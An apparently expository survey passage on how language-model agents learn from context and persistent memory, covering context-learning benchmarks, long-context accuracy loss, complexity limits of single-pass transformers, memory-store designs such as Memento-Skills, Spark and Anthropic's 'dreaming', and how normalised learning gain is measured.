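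Some of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counts a task as solved only if the model meets every requirement. If a task has 17 requirements and a model has a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it solves 0.92¹⁷, or about 24%, of such tasks. Real requirements are not independent, but a score of 24% is compatible with answers that are mostly right. An agent that omits the airspace request has still failed, even if the rest of its answer is right.

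Pass rates also depend on the judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Dou and colleagues found more than 90% agreement between GPT-5.1 and two other judges, but judges who agree on 90% of answers can still report pass rates that differ by up to ten percentage points. When *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, five models given the full contexts passed only 1.7% to 6.6% of the tasks. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result, which may reflect very strict judging.

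The requirements rarely depended on information missing from the prompt, which would have been a more serious problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the items it examined to the task or the context and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive (the rest were too short to assess). It also tested twelve methods for helping models use a context, which gave limited gains over providing the whole text.

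Later results are only slightly better. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, reports 27.0% for Kimi-K3 and 27.6% for Hy4-preview. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gives the best published result as 28.1%, which GPT-5.1 reached with a method that lists requirements from the context, then checks and repairs the answer. Everyday material seems to be harder still. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion set of 405 tasks based on material such as messy group chats and personal records, the best of ten models scored 19.3% and the average was 13.8%.

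### Accuracy falls as the context fills

An agent that keeps adding to its context gives the model more to learn from, but a longer text is harder to use, partly because the relevant passage is harder to find. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separated that difficulty from the effect of length itself, using five models and four tasks. Performance fell as the input grew, even when the model could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. Shortening the input reduced the drop.

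Newer models have the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing free text. On a set of questions about long documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, though the questions about longer documents may also have been harder. Another test placed a key sentence at different points in a long text, and all three models did worst when it was near the middle.

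Long contexts can also make models invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all were less accurate on the longer inputs. Most also made up more answers about things the documents never mentioned. The rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

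Other results are milder. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 98.5% on 200 questions with no added text and 98%, one fewer correct answer, with 15,000 added words. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that irrelevant text hurt performance considerably on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, and much less on SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage. An agent may therefore do fine when it looks up one setting in a long log, but it is more at risk when it has to connect an error from its third session with a change in its thirtieth.

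The attention formula suggests that dilution may be one cause of the decline in accuracy. The shares a_ij add up to 1, so each additional token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. With 1,000 other tokens, its share is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1,000), or about 13%. With 10,000, it is about 1.5%. If its lead were 10 points, its share would be about 69% even with 10,000 others. A model can therefore limit dilution if training has taught it to score relevant tokens highly enough, but frozen weights limit the lead it can give them. The accuracy tests don't establish that dilution causes the decline.

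Developers can reduce the problem by giving the model less to read at a time. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found that accuracy at looking up stored items fell rapidly once inputs exceeded tens of thousands of tokens, and identified when splitting the input between several calls works better. Splitting works less well if the answer depends on connections between the parts.

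### What one pass can compute

A model may read a rule correctly and still be unable to apply it in one pass. It produces each token by running the input through its layers once, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. This limits how many operations it can do in sequence, where each needs the result of the one before.

Theorists make this precise with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that such circuits can closely approximate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Most complexity theorists believe that deciding whether two points in a network are connected is not in TC⁰. If so, no transformer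 with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can, in a single pass, tell from a list of roads whether one town can be reached from another, for road networks of every size. Making the layers wider is impractical, because *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the width would have to grow drastically with the input.

Written reasoning helps because it lets the model use its layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the example of tracking five objects as they are rearranged. If the starting order is ABCDE, swapping the first two objects gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and then swapping the first and third gives ACBDE. To name the final order immediately, the model has to work out all the swaps in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the order after each swap, it only has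 to apply one swap at a time to the last order it wrote.

The same work proves that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. If the number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, the usual definition of what a computer can solve in a feasible time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, however, the transformer remains within TC⁰.

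These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and don't establish where a particular model will fail. A transformer could combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 rearrangements and 20 for a million, so a model with dozens of layers might in principle handle long sequences of rearrangements in one pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that depth growing at this rate is enough for the road network problem. The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

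Written steps also take up room in the context. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of N, there are at most V + V² + … + Vᴺ possible contexts. This number is enormous but finite, so a model with no other memory cannot carry out every computation a Turing machine can. Files remove this restriction, because the agent can write down an intermediate result, clear its context and read the result back later. It can often do better by writing a short program for the swaps and running it a million times on an ordinary computer.

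### Fifty sessions in a window of a million tokens

Suppose an agent's model has a context window of 1,000,000 tokens, and each session leaves a record of 20,000 tokens. Fifty records fill the window. At one session a day, the agent has no room for a new task on day 51 unless it drops or summarises some of the earlier records.

If the harness drops the oldest record, the agent loses anything it learned only on the first day, which might include the meaning of g2. If the harness instead summarises each record in 1,000 tokens, the 50 summaries take up 50,000 tokens. The window can hold 980 summaries and still leave 20,000 tokens for the current session, so the agent can continue for more than two and a half years. But whoever writes a summary has to guess what later tasks will need.

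How much an agent loses by merging its records depends on the work. The structure of one database might fit on a page, and after a few sessions most records would only repeat it, so merging them would lose very little, however many sessions followed. But no short description can replace the details of every customer's case, so a support agent that needs those details has to keep the full records in a memory store until a task requires them.

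Using the whole window is also slow and expensive. With 49 old records in the context, the model compares each new token with about a million earlier ones, instead of at most 20,000 in a fresh session. If accuracy declines with length, the agent might also do worse with the full records than with good summaries. The document-question tests described above stop at 200,000 tokens, so they don't show how much worse.

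*Context Language Models* (2026) tested agents on tasks long enough to fill their context window. Agents running on Qwen3.6-27B spent twelve hours on each of ten tasks improving a code repository, with a limit of 128,000 tokens of context. With the basic harness, they stopped improving within the first two hours. With any of three methods for managing context, they kept improving for the full twelve. One of these methods lets the model decide when and how to edit its context, and it works better with more capable models. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3.6-27B edited its context an average of 2.6 times per task. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.4 edits and made none in half of the tasks.

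### Which limits could better models remove?

Better training would not let a frozen model use text outside its window, or a fact that is in neither its context nor its weights. The limit on what it can compute in a single pass is nearly as firm, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold. But these limits apply to one call to the model. An agent can make many calls, write files, run programs and query a database to find out what g2 means, so the limits constrain the agent less than the model inside it.

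Training can, however, raise the low scores on CL-bench. The AllSpark Team took public documents, changed the names and numbers so that a model could not answer from memory, and generated about 10,000 questions on them. Training on a larger model's answers raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for meeting more of the requirements, raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

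Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the test's style, since the training documents covered 16 of its 18 subject areas. On CL-bench Life, the score rose only from 8.4% to 13.8%. Still, the first stage of training also raised the score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, from 47.4% to 63.8%, although much of that gain disappeared after the reinforcement learning. Learning from context seems to be at least partly a trainable skill, though training it is up to the developer.

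Declining accuracy in long contexts also looks more like a weakness of present models than a fundamental limit. No theorem implies that a model must lose accuracy at 20,000 tokens, and the loss varies greatly between models. The failure on sums of lines and waves is harder to classify. Broader training would presumably cover that case, but nobody has shown that it would cover every combination an agent might meet.

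A levelling curve in an experiment can easily pass for a limit of principle. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, let agents work on 134 tasks for twelve hours each and found that average performance closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time in hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to that level, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted S_max is 55%, and the curve reaches 51% after twelve hours. GLM 5.1 has a higher S_max of 63%, but its curve reaches only 38% after twelve hours and would take about six months of continuous work to reach 60%. GLM 5.1's S_max is therefore a long extrapolation from twelve hours of data. Even a well-measured S_max would describe only one model on these tasks, not what context can do in general.

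## How do agents carry experience from one session to the next?

While an agent's weights stay frozen, it can carry what it learns from one session to the next only through its memory store. This is difficult, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), because the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese summary of that work, reports that Anthropic defines agent memory as knowledge from an agent's tasks and conversations that lasts between sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and *compaction*, in which an agent summarises its earlier work so it can continue in a fresh context window.

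### The memory cycle

Suppose the agent working on the product-review database reports an average price of $2,499 on Monday, when the correct answer is $24.99, and someone tells it the answer is wrong. For Tuesday's session to avoid the mistake, the lesson has to pass through five steps. A sixth step keeps the lesson accurate afterwards.

The harness first *records* the session by saving a log of the queries, the results, the answer and the feedback. Recording takes no judgement, but if the log omits the feedback, no later step can recover the lesson.

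The same model then usually *selects* what to keep, in an extra call at the end of the task. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic regards a memory as a prediction, so an agent that writes down a tested rule is predicting that it will rely on the rule again. A note is worth keeping if the chance that a later task needs it, times the work it would save, exceeds the work of storing and reading it. The unit of the price column is clearly worth keeping because many questions involve prices, but Monday's average price is worth keeping only if somebody asks the same question again.

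The agent has to *store* the lesson in a form that a later search can find. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a memory system called Spark, in which each entry has a title, the lesson and a question that a future agent might ask during a task. The entry about cents could have the question "What unit are the prices in?", because an agent that doesn't know the prices are in cents won't search for "cents".

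The next session has to *retrieve* the entry. Some harnesses search the store automatically, while others leave it to the agent, which may not search. The search method matters too. *Memento-Skills* compared three methods on 140 artificial requests, each with one right skill. Keyword search ranked the right skill first for 32% of requests. A general embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, did so for 54%, and a version trained for choosing skills did so for 60%. When the agent carried out real tasks using these methods, it succeeded in 50%, 79% and 80% of cases respectively, so the special training raised the success rate by only one percentage point over the general model.

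The harness then *inserts* the entry into the context. It can give the agent the most important notes at the start of every task, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. But Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of Anthropic's experiments, warns that an error in one of these notes goes into every later task.

If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson reaches Tuesday's context about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If a search fails, a later one may still find the lesson, but a lesson the agent didn't select is permanently lost unless the harness kept the log.

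Finally, someone has to *revise* the store by correcting outdated entries, merging duplicates and resolving contradictions. For instance, the note about prices needs correcting once the database has its column of updated prices. Spark does some of this revision continuously, and ranks entries partly by whether agents found them useful.

### Five forms for one lesson

Memory systems differ most visibly in what they store. After Monday's mistake, the store might contain any of these:

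| Form | Entry after the mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Every query and result, the wrong answer and the feedback | It is long, and the next session has to find the lesson in it |
| Written reflection | "I took cents for dollars. I should check units before averaging." | The model may have misjudged the cause |
| Playbook | A new line under "Prices": g2_reviews uses whole cents | Lines accumulate and can contradict one another |
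| Past case | The question, the query and the result, marked as wrong | It helps only with similar questions |
| Skill | A script that checks the units and then computes the average | A fault in the script recurs at every use |

Written reflections go back to *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the harness puts it into the context for the next attempt at the same task. Tablan and colleagues class this as improvement within a task. Later systems also store reflections for other tasks, and some draw lessons from successes too.

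A playbook collects advice in one document, and it loses detail if the model rewrites the whole document after each task. The model tends to shorten the text each time, and a dropped line never comes back because the next rewrite starts from the shortened version. If each rewrite keeps 98% of the lines, only about 36% of the original lines remain after 50 rewrites (0.98⁵⁰).

The loss can also happen all at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ACE method, describes a playbook that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite, after which the agent did worse than with no playbook. ACE therefore never rewrites the whole document. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the result, and a third turns them into a few separate entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, leaving lines that need no change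 as they were. Summaries carry a similar risk. Tablan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zahn and Chana in which compacting a context lost 60% of its facts and dropped some instructions about behaviour without warning.

Stores of past cases keep the situation, the action and the result, and leave it to the model to adapt them. *Memento-Skills* takes a formula from an earlier system of this kind, Memento 2, for how far an agent with such a store can fall short of the best possible one:

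shortfall ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · (ε(r) + δ).

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The radius r is the farthest a new situation can be from the nearest stored case. ε(r) is the model's error in adapting a case from that distance, and δ is the error from retrieving the wrong case. Storing more cases makes r smaller, so the agent has less adapting to do.

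In practice the guarantee is weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the factor in front is 200. But the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound is useful only if the two errors add up to less than 0.05. For a task unlike any stored case, r is large and the formula gives no useful bound.

Skills as a form of memory go back to *Voyager* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played Minecraft. It wrote short programs for tasks in the game, saved the ones that worked and reused them in later programs. With a saved program, the model doesn't have to work out the same procedure again, and the agent can test the program before relying on it.

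### How Memento-Skills rewrites its own procedures

A skill in *Memento-Skills* is a folder with written instructions and, if necessary, scripts and prompts. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and using a terminal. For each practice task it goes through the following loop:

1. **Observe.** The agent receives the task together with general tips from earlier failures.
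2. **Read.** The retrieval model picks a skill. If none fits, the agent can write a new one.
3. **Act.** The frozen language model follows the skill and gives an answer.
4. **Judge.** Another model call compares the answer with the correct one.
5. **Write.** The system updates the skill's success rate, which is its successes divided by its uses. If the answer was right, the agent moves on. If it was wrong, the agent
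   - adds a general tip to its collection;
   - identifies the skill most responsible for the failure;
   - rewrites that skill's files, or designs a different skill if the success rate has fallen below a threshold after a minimum number of uses;
   - runs the changed skill on a made-up test case, and restores the old version if it fails;
   - tries the task again, up to a fixed number of times.

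The threshold is there because a skill that has worked eight times out of ten probably needs a small repair, while one that has worked twice in ten probably takes the wrong approach. The test case is meant to catch repairs that break something else, but a single made-up case can catch only a few of them.

The Memento-Team ran this loop with Gemini-3.1-Flash on two sets of questions. GAIA (General AI Assistants) questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) questions are very hard and were written by experts in eight academic subjects. The agent practised on 100 GAIA questions and then answered 65 new ones. For HLE, it practised on 788 questions and then answered 342 new ones.

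| | Practice questions, first round | Practice questions, last round | New questions, full system | New questions, no skill rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 65.1% | 91.6% | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| HLE | 30.8% | 54.5% | 38.7% | 17.9% |

The rise on the practice questions is weak evidence of learning, because the agent was retrying questions after the judge had marked its answers wrong. The new questions are a better test. On HLE, the full system correctly answered about 71 more of the 342 new questions than the version that never rewrote its skills, far more than chance would explain. Its library had grown from 5 to 235 skills, and it often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

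The GAIA result is less convincing. The 13.7-point difference is about nine questions out of 65. In the test, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in practice, because no test question was similar enough. The gain must come from a few skills, from the general tips or partly from luck. The full system also did about as well on the test questions as on its first try at the practice questions, when it had hardly any skills, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

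Neither test has a stateless baseline. The version without rewriting still retrieves skills and collects feedback, so the comparison measures the effect of rewriting rather than memory as a whole. The loop also needs a judge that has the correct answer, which is normal for practice questions but rare in deployment.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

A deployed agent often finds out whether its work was right, for example when a customer accepts a solution or an employee corrects a draft before sending it. Tablan and colleagues tested whether such feedback is enough for an agent with frozen weights to improve. They used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another model. The agent can read and change the bank's database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the correct state. The bank's rules are spread over about 700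 documents that the agent has to search. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models solve only about 40% of the tasks.

The baseline agent searches these documents afresh every time and keeps nothing. Two other agents also have a memory store, which starts empty. After each conversation, one learns only whether it succeeded, while the other also receives the correct sequence of actions if it failed. Each agent made four complete passes through the 97 tasks.

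After the conversation, the agent gets an extra turn to save the feedback to memory as a rule that links a situation to an action. The system discards anything the agent tries to save earlier, so the agent can't store a confident mistake before it gets the verdict. Suppose a frequent traveller wants a cash-back card without an annual fee, and the agent applies for card A when card B was right. If the agent learns only that card A was wrong, it may write: "WHEN a frequent traveller wants cash back and no annual fee, do NOT apply for card A." If it also learns the right answer, it ends the rule with "THEN apply for card B." If the bank has ten cards, the first rule still leaves nine, so the agent could fail several more times before it finds the right one.

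Several safeguards keep the rules precise. The harness shows the agent where its actions differed from the correct ones. It rejects a rule that omits a decisive detail, such as the card's name or an amount. If two similar situations call for different actions, the agent writes one rule with two branches. After a success, the harness lists the actions that changed the database, because the agent might otherwise attribute the success to its last action, such as transferring the call.

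With Mistral Large as the model, the baseline succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts and the agent with verdicts in 10.3%. The agent with corrections succeeded in 17.0%, about 2.6 times the baseline rate. It solved 9 tasks in the first round and 18, 16 and 23 in the next three. Of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, the agent with corrections solved 22 and the agent with verdicts solved 5. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded in 24.8% of its attempts without memory and 39.7% with corrections.

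The gain persists between conversations, since every attempt is a new conversation and only the store connects them, but it isn't fully reliable. When Mistral Large with corrections solved a task, it solved it again in the next round 65% of the time. The baseline, which remembered nothing, repeated its successes 61% of the time because they were concentrated on a few easy tasks. With verdicts alone, the agent repeated its successes 88% of the time, perhaps because those rules mostly recorded methods it had found and carried out itself.

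There is little sign that lessons transfer to new tasks. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, so lessons that carried over should have raised first-round scores. Yet Mistral Large solved 5 tasks with verdicts and 9 with corrections in that round, against 6 for the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 against 22. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule. The stores did transfer between agents, helping a different model with the same tasks.

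Much of the agent's gain on the 22 newly solved tasks came from applying answers supplied from outside, because it received the correct actions after each failure. The 5 tasks it solved with verdicts alone are a better measure of what it could discover for itself. The baseline also had four attempts at each task, but a few more fresh attempts would probably have solved some of the 22 without memory. The published outcomes for each task show that the agent solved 3 of them in the first round, before it had any lesson from them, and solved 13 only once in four attempts.

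Tablan and colleagues argue that the store does more than cache answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. That's true, and it makes the result more useful than a lookup table. Still, the experiment shows the agent getting better at handling situations that recur, which is local adaptation. This may be just what a bank needs if it gets the same requests every week.

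The numbers warrant some caution because each condition ran only once and the three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark. The agent also received correct feedback every time, which real customers don't always give. A wrong correction would have become a rule that the agent was told never to weaken.

### Revising notes between sessions

A note written just after a task records what the agent believed at the time, which later sessions may show to be wrong. An agent in the middle of a task has little reason to check its old notes, so consolidation gives that job to a separate process. 机器之心 traces the idea to *sleep-time compute*, a proposal by researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley to let a model reorganise its existing context while nobody is using it. Developers call this idle-time work on memory *dreaming*, by analogy with the way the sleeping brain replays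 recent experience.

Anthropic sells a version of this to developers. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new store. It leaves the old store intact, so a developer can go back to it if the new one is worse.

Anthropic's research divides memory into four layers, which IT之家 lists as session logs, notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and the text inserted into the context. A process called dreaming uses the logs to correct the notes and build the wiki.

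In one experiment, two Claude models chose what notes to keep while playing *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Each had a folder for notes and about 10,000 steps. According to Qubit, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote almost a million characters across 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. The newer Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges.

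Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object or character. Its notes went out of date as the game moved on, and it spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not details like its money and position, which it could read off the screen at any time.

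This is sensible advice about what to select, but the experiment doesn't show that better notes led to the extra badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might have won four badges without notes. Thomas also points out, in the French report *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, that each model was run only once. To isolate the effect of memory, one would have to run the same model many times with each set of notes, or with none.

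A second Pokémon experiment comes closer to this. The player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east, and there is a healing centre near the western entrance. Claude had wrongly noted that the centre was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it thought it had already crossed the cave. With this note saved, it fell from the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave.

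The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the error and corrected the entry. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

Here the starting notes were the same and the main difference was the correction, so the correction very probably caused the change in behaviour. This evidence comes from a single note, and the review may have improved other entries too. But it shows how one false sentence can mislead an agent repeatedly. A harness should therefore keep the raw logs even if no session reads them in full, because without the log the model would have had only the false note to go on.

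Dreaming can also organise material that the agent didn't produce itself. Anthropic had agents running on Claude Opus 5 write and revise a wiki over 128 sessions, based on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. The documents contained some 420 million tokens, 420 times what a million-token context window can hold. To test the wiki's quality, the researchers had a model answer 25 questions using only the wiki. Its answers met 13% of the scoring criteria after 2 sessions and 48% after 128.

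That is a large improvement, but ordinary search did better than the finished wiki. With search alone, the model met 53% of the criteria according to Qubit, or 54% according to IT之家. With search and the wiki together, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. With only 25 questions, a difference of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance. In another test, on documents about mergers and acquisitions, the wiki beat direct search. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports 87% against 73% on questions that required connecting several sources. One would expect a wiki to help most with such questions, because it already contains the connections.

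Whether a wiki saves tokens overall depends on how often people use it. If building it meant reading all 420 million tokens once, a saving of 20,000 tokens per question would offset that after 21,000 questions. The experiment is also better evidence about preparing documents than about learning from work. The agents improved a wiki about one company, and nothing in the experiment indicates that they would answer questions about another company any better.

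Reviewing notes costs money, so an agent can't constantly recheck all of them. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend checking notes more often if they go out of date quickly or the agent uses them a lot. The researchers also found that the more capable Claude models did better when they were told only that they could take notes for later tasks, and were left to decide what to write. Detailed rules for note-taking may therefore become less useful as models improve.

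Google's Dream-RSI instead uses old records to test new search strategies, which are rules for deciding what to try next. For the database agent, a rule might be to list every table before running any other query, or to give up on a table after two failed queries. Replaying old sessions to compare these rules takes little compute because the results are already in the logs.

Recorded work can't settle every comparison, however. A log contains results only for the actions the agent took. If the agent never queried the table of customer accounts, the log can't show what a strategy that starts there would have found. Testing many strategies on the same records also favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 strategies each have a 50% chance of solving any task, independently of one another. If all are tried on 20 recorded tasks, there is an 88% chance that at least one solves 15 or more, even though none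 is better than the rest. Finding out that the winner was only lucky would require testing it on new tasks.

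## Do agents with memory improve as they gain experience?

Often they do, but how much depends on the kind of work, and in some tests memory makes an agent worse.

### Why a high score does not show learning

Suppose agent A averages 0.8 points out of 1 on a sequence of tasks and agent B averages 0.5. A is the better agent, but if it also averages 0.8 when its harness wipes the memory store before every task, it has learned nothing useful from experience. If B averages only 0.2 without memory, it has learned a lot.

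Asawa and colleagues use this comparison to measure learning in Continual Learning Bench. Their normalised gain is

gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward).

The stateful reward is the agent's average reward when it carries its experience from task to task, and the stateless reward is its average when it does not. B's gain is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 37.5%, and A's is zero.

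The denominator is how much the agent's score could still have risen. An agent that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has a gain of 50%, while one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has a gain of 25%, although memory added 0.2 points to both. If memory lowers the score, the gain is negative, and it can be very negative for a strong agent, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −100%.

A system can score highest on the benchmark without gaining the most from its memory. On the 19 software repairs, the playbook system ACE, running on GPT-5.4, had the highest total of any system, 11.6 points out of 19, but it scored 10.0 without its memory. Mem0, another memory system on the same model, scored 11.1 with memory and 8.1 without, so its memory added almost twice as much.

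An agent can also learn and still do badly. On a series of medical forecasts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest score. Its forecasts were less accurate than predicting the average survival rate for every group of patients, and they were even worse without the notepad.

### A benchmark with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built six sequences of tasks, one of which is the questions about Amazon reviews. Each sequence has regularities that an agent can find only by working on the tasks. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that early tasks revealed something useful for later ones.

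| Work | Length | What the agent can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment | More channels start transmitting |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are | The last ten bugs come from a different repository |
| Disease forecasting | 20 data sets | How patients' traits affect survival | Five studies record different traits under different names |
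| Database questions | 40 questions | The layout and units of the tables | Tables and columns change after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The agent sees a different store each year |

Only some of these changes make old knowledge wrong. A new poker opponent calls for a new strategy, and the database update invalidates some old notes. New radio channels only add to the list, and the facts behind the disease and the furniture sales stay the same, though the data look different each time.

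The simplest way to carry experience forward in these tests is to keep the transcript of every earlier task in the context until the window overflows. With a notepad, the model instead updates a page of notes at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE adds to its playbook after each task.

Keeping the full context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the highest average gain, 25.4%, and cost about $30 for all six sequences. The notepad with the same model gained 18.2%. ACE gained only 8.6% and was the most expensive system, at about $63. But ACE ran on GPT-5.4, so the fair comparison is with full context on that model, which gained 20.1%. Also on GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and the notepad 7.8%.

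None of the memory systems clearly beat simply keeping everything in context on sequences this short. Asawa and colleagues go further, concluding that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems. That's right for ACE, and for the notepad on two of the three models that used it, but Mem0 did just as well.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Applying the formula to the published totals for each sequence gives these gains, in percent:

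| Work | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Software repair | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Disease forecasting | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Database questions | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales forecasting | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
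| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the winner's average, which would be about 16% without it. In that sequence, the agent forecasts demand at three stores, but each year it receives only the past year's figures for one store, and the company deletes older figures. An agent with memory can save the figures and fit its forecasts to several years of data, while an agent without memory can hardly estimate growth from a single year. Most of the gain probably comes from the agent having more data rather than becoming a better forecaster.

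Radio monitoring is similar. A transmitter may be silent during a scan, and the agent gets credit for remembering that it exists. These gains are knowledge about one place, and the benchmark doesn't test whether that knowledge helps elsewhere. The software sequence comes closest to testing this, because an agent could carry general debugging habits from the first repository to the second.

The maximum gain is often out of reach, so an agent with a gain of 25% may have learned more than a quarter of what it could have. A perfect score in software repair would require fixing every bug in a single step. In radio monitoring, the scoring counts every channel from the first scan, including some that hardly transmit until much later. The gain is therefore better for comparing systems than for judging how close any of them is to perfect learning.

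Small differences between systems are also weak evidence that one is better. Each result averages five runs, and the 95% confidence interval is ±3.6 points for the winner and ±9.1 points for full context on GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues ran each memoryless baseline only once, and the intervals don't account for random variation in that run.

### How memory makes an agent worse

The worst result in the table is −25%, for poker. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) without memory, 340 with the full transcript and only 115 with the notepad. The cards and opponents were the same, so either the notes or the distraction of using the notepad must have made the model play worse.

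The loss may be due to false generalisation, in which an agent turns a lesson about one situation into a rule for all of them. The first opponent calls every bet, so a large bet with a fairly good hand makes money. A later opponent usually folds to that bet unless he has a better hand, so an agent that followed the note "bet large with good hands" would lose money against him. The full transcript at least shows which opponent each lesson came from.

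An agent can make the same error in the database sequence. After question 20, the agent should switch to the new price column for electronics. The reviews of office products also get a new column, which records whether a purchase was verified, but it covers only 70% of the rows. An agent that concludes from the prices that newer columns are better will undercount verified purchases.

Beliefs can also become outdated, as with a note about the old price column. The same update splits the dates of musical instrument reviews into separate year and month columns and deletes 30% of the old dates, so a count based on the old column may be about 30% too low. Asawa and colleagues found that leading systems often kept early false beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

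Other agents revised their conclusions too easily. In one sales forecasting task, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and predicted sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. When its score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and predicted that sales would climb from 321 to 580 over five years. The score covers 75 forecasts, so a drop of 0.009 is almost no evidence about one bed frame. The agent would have done better to keep its long-run estimate and adjust it slightly.

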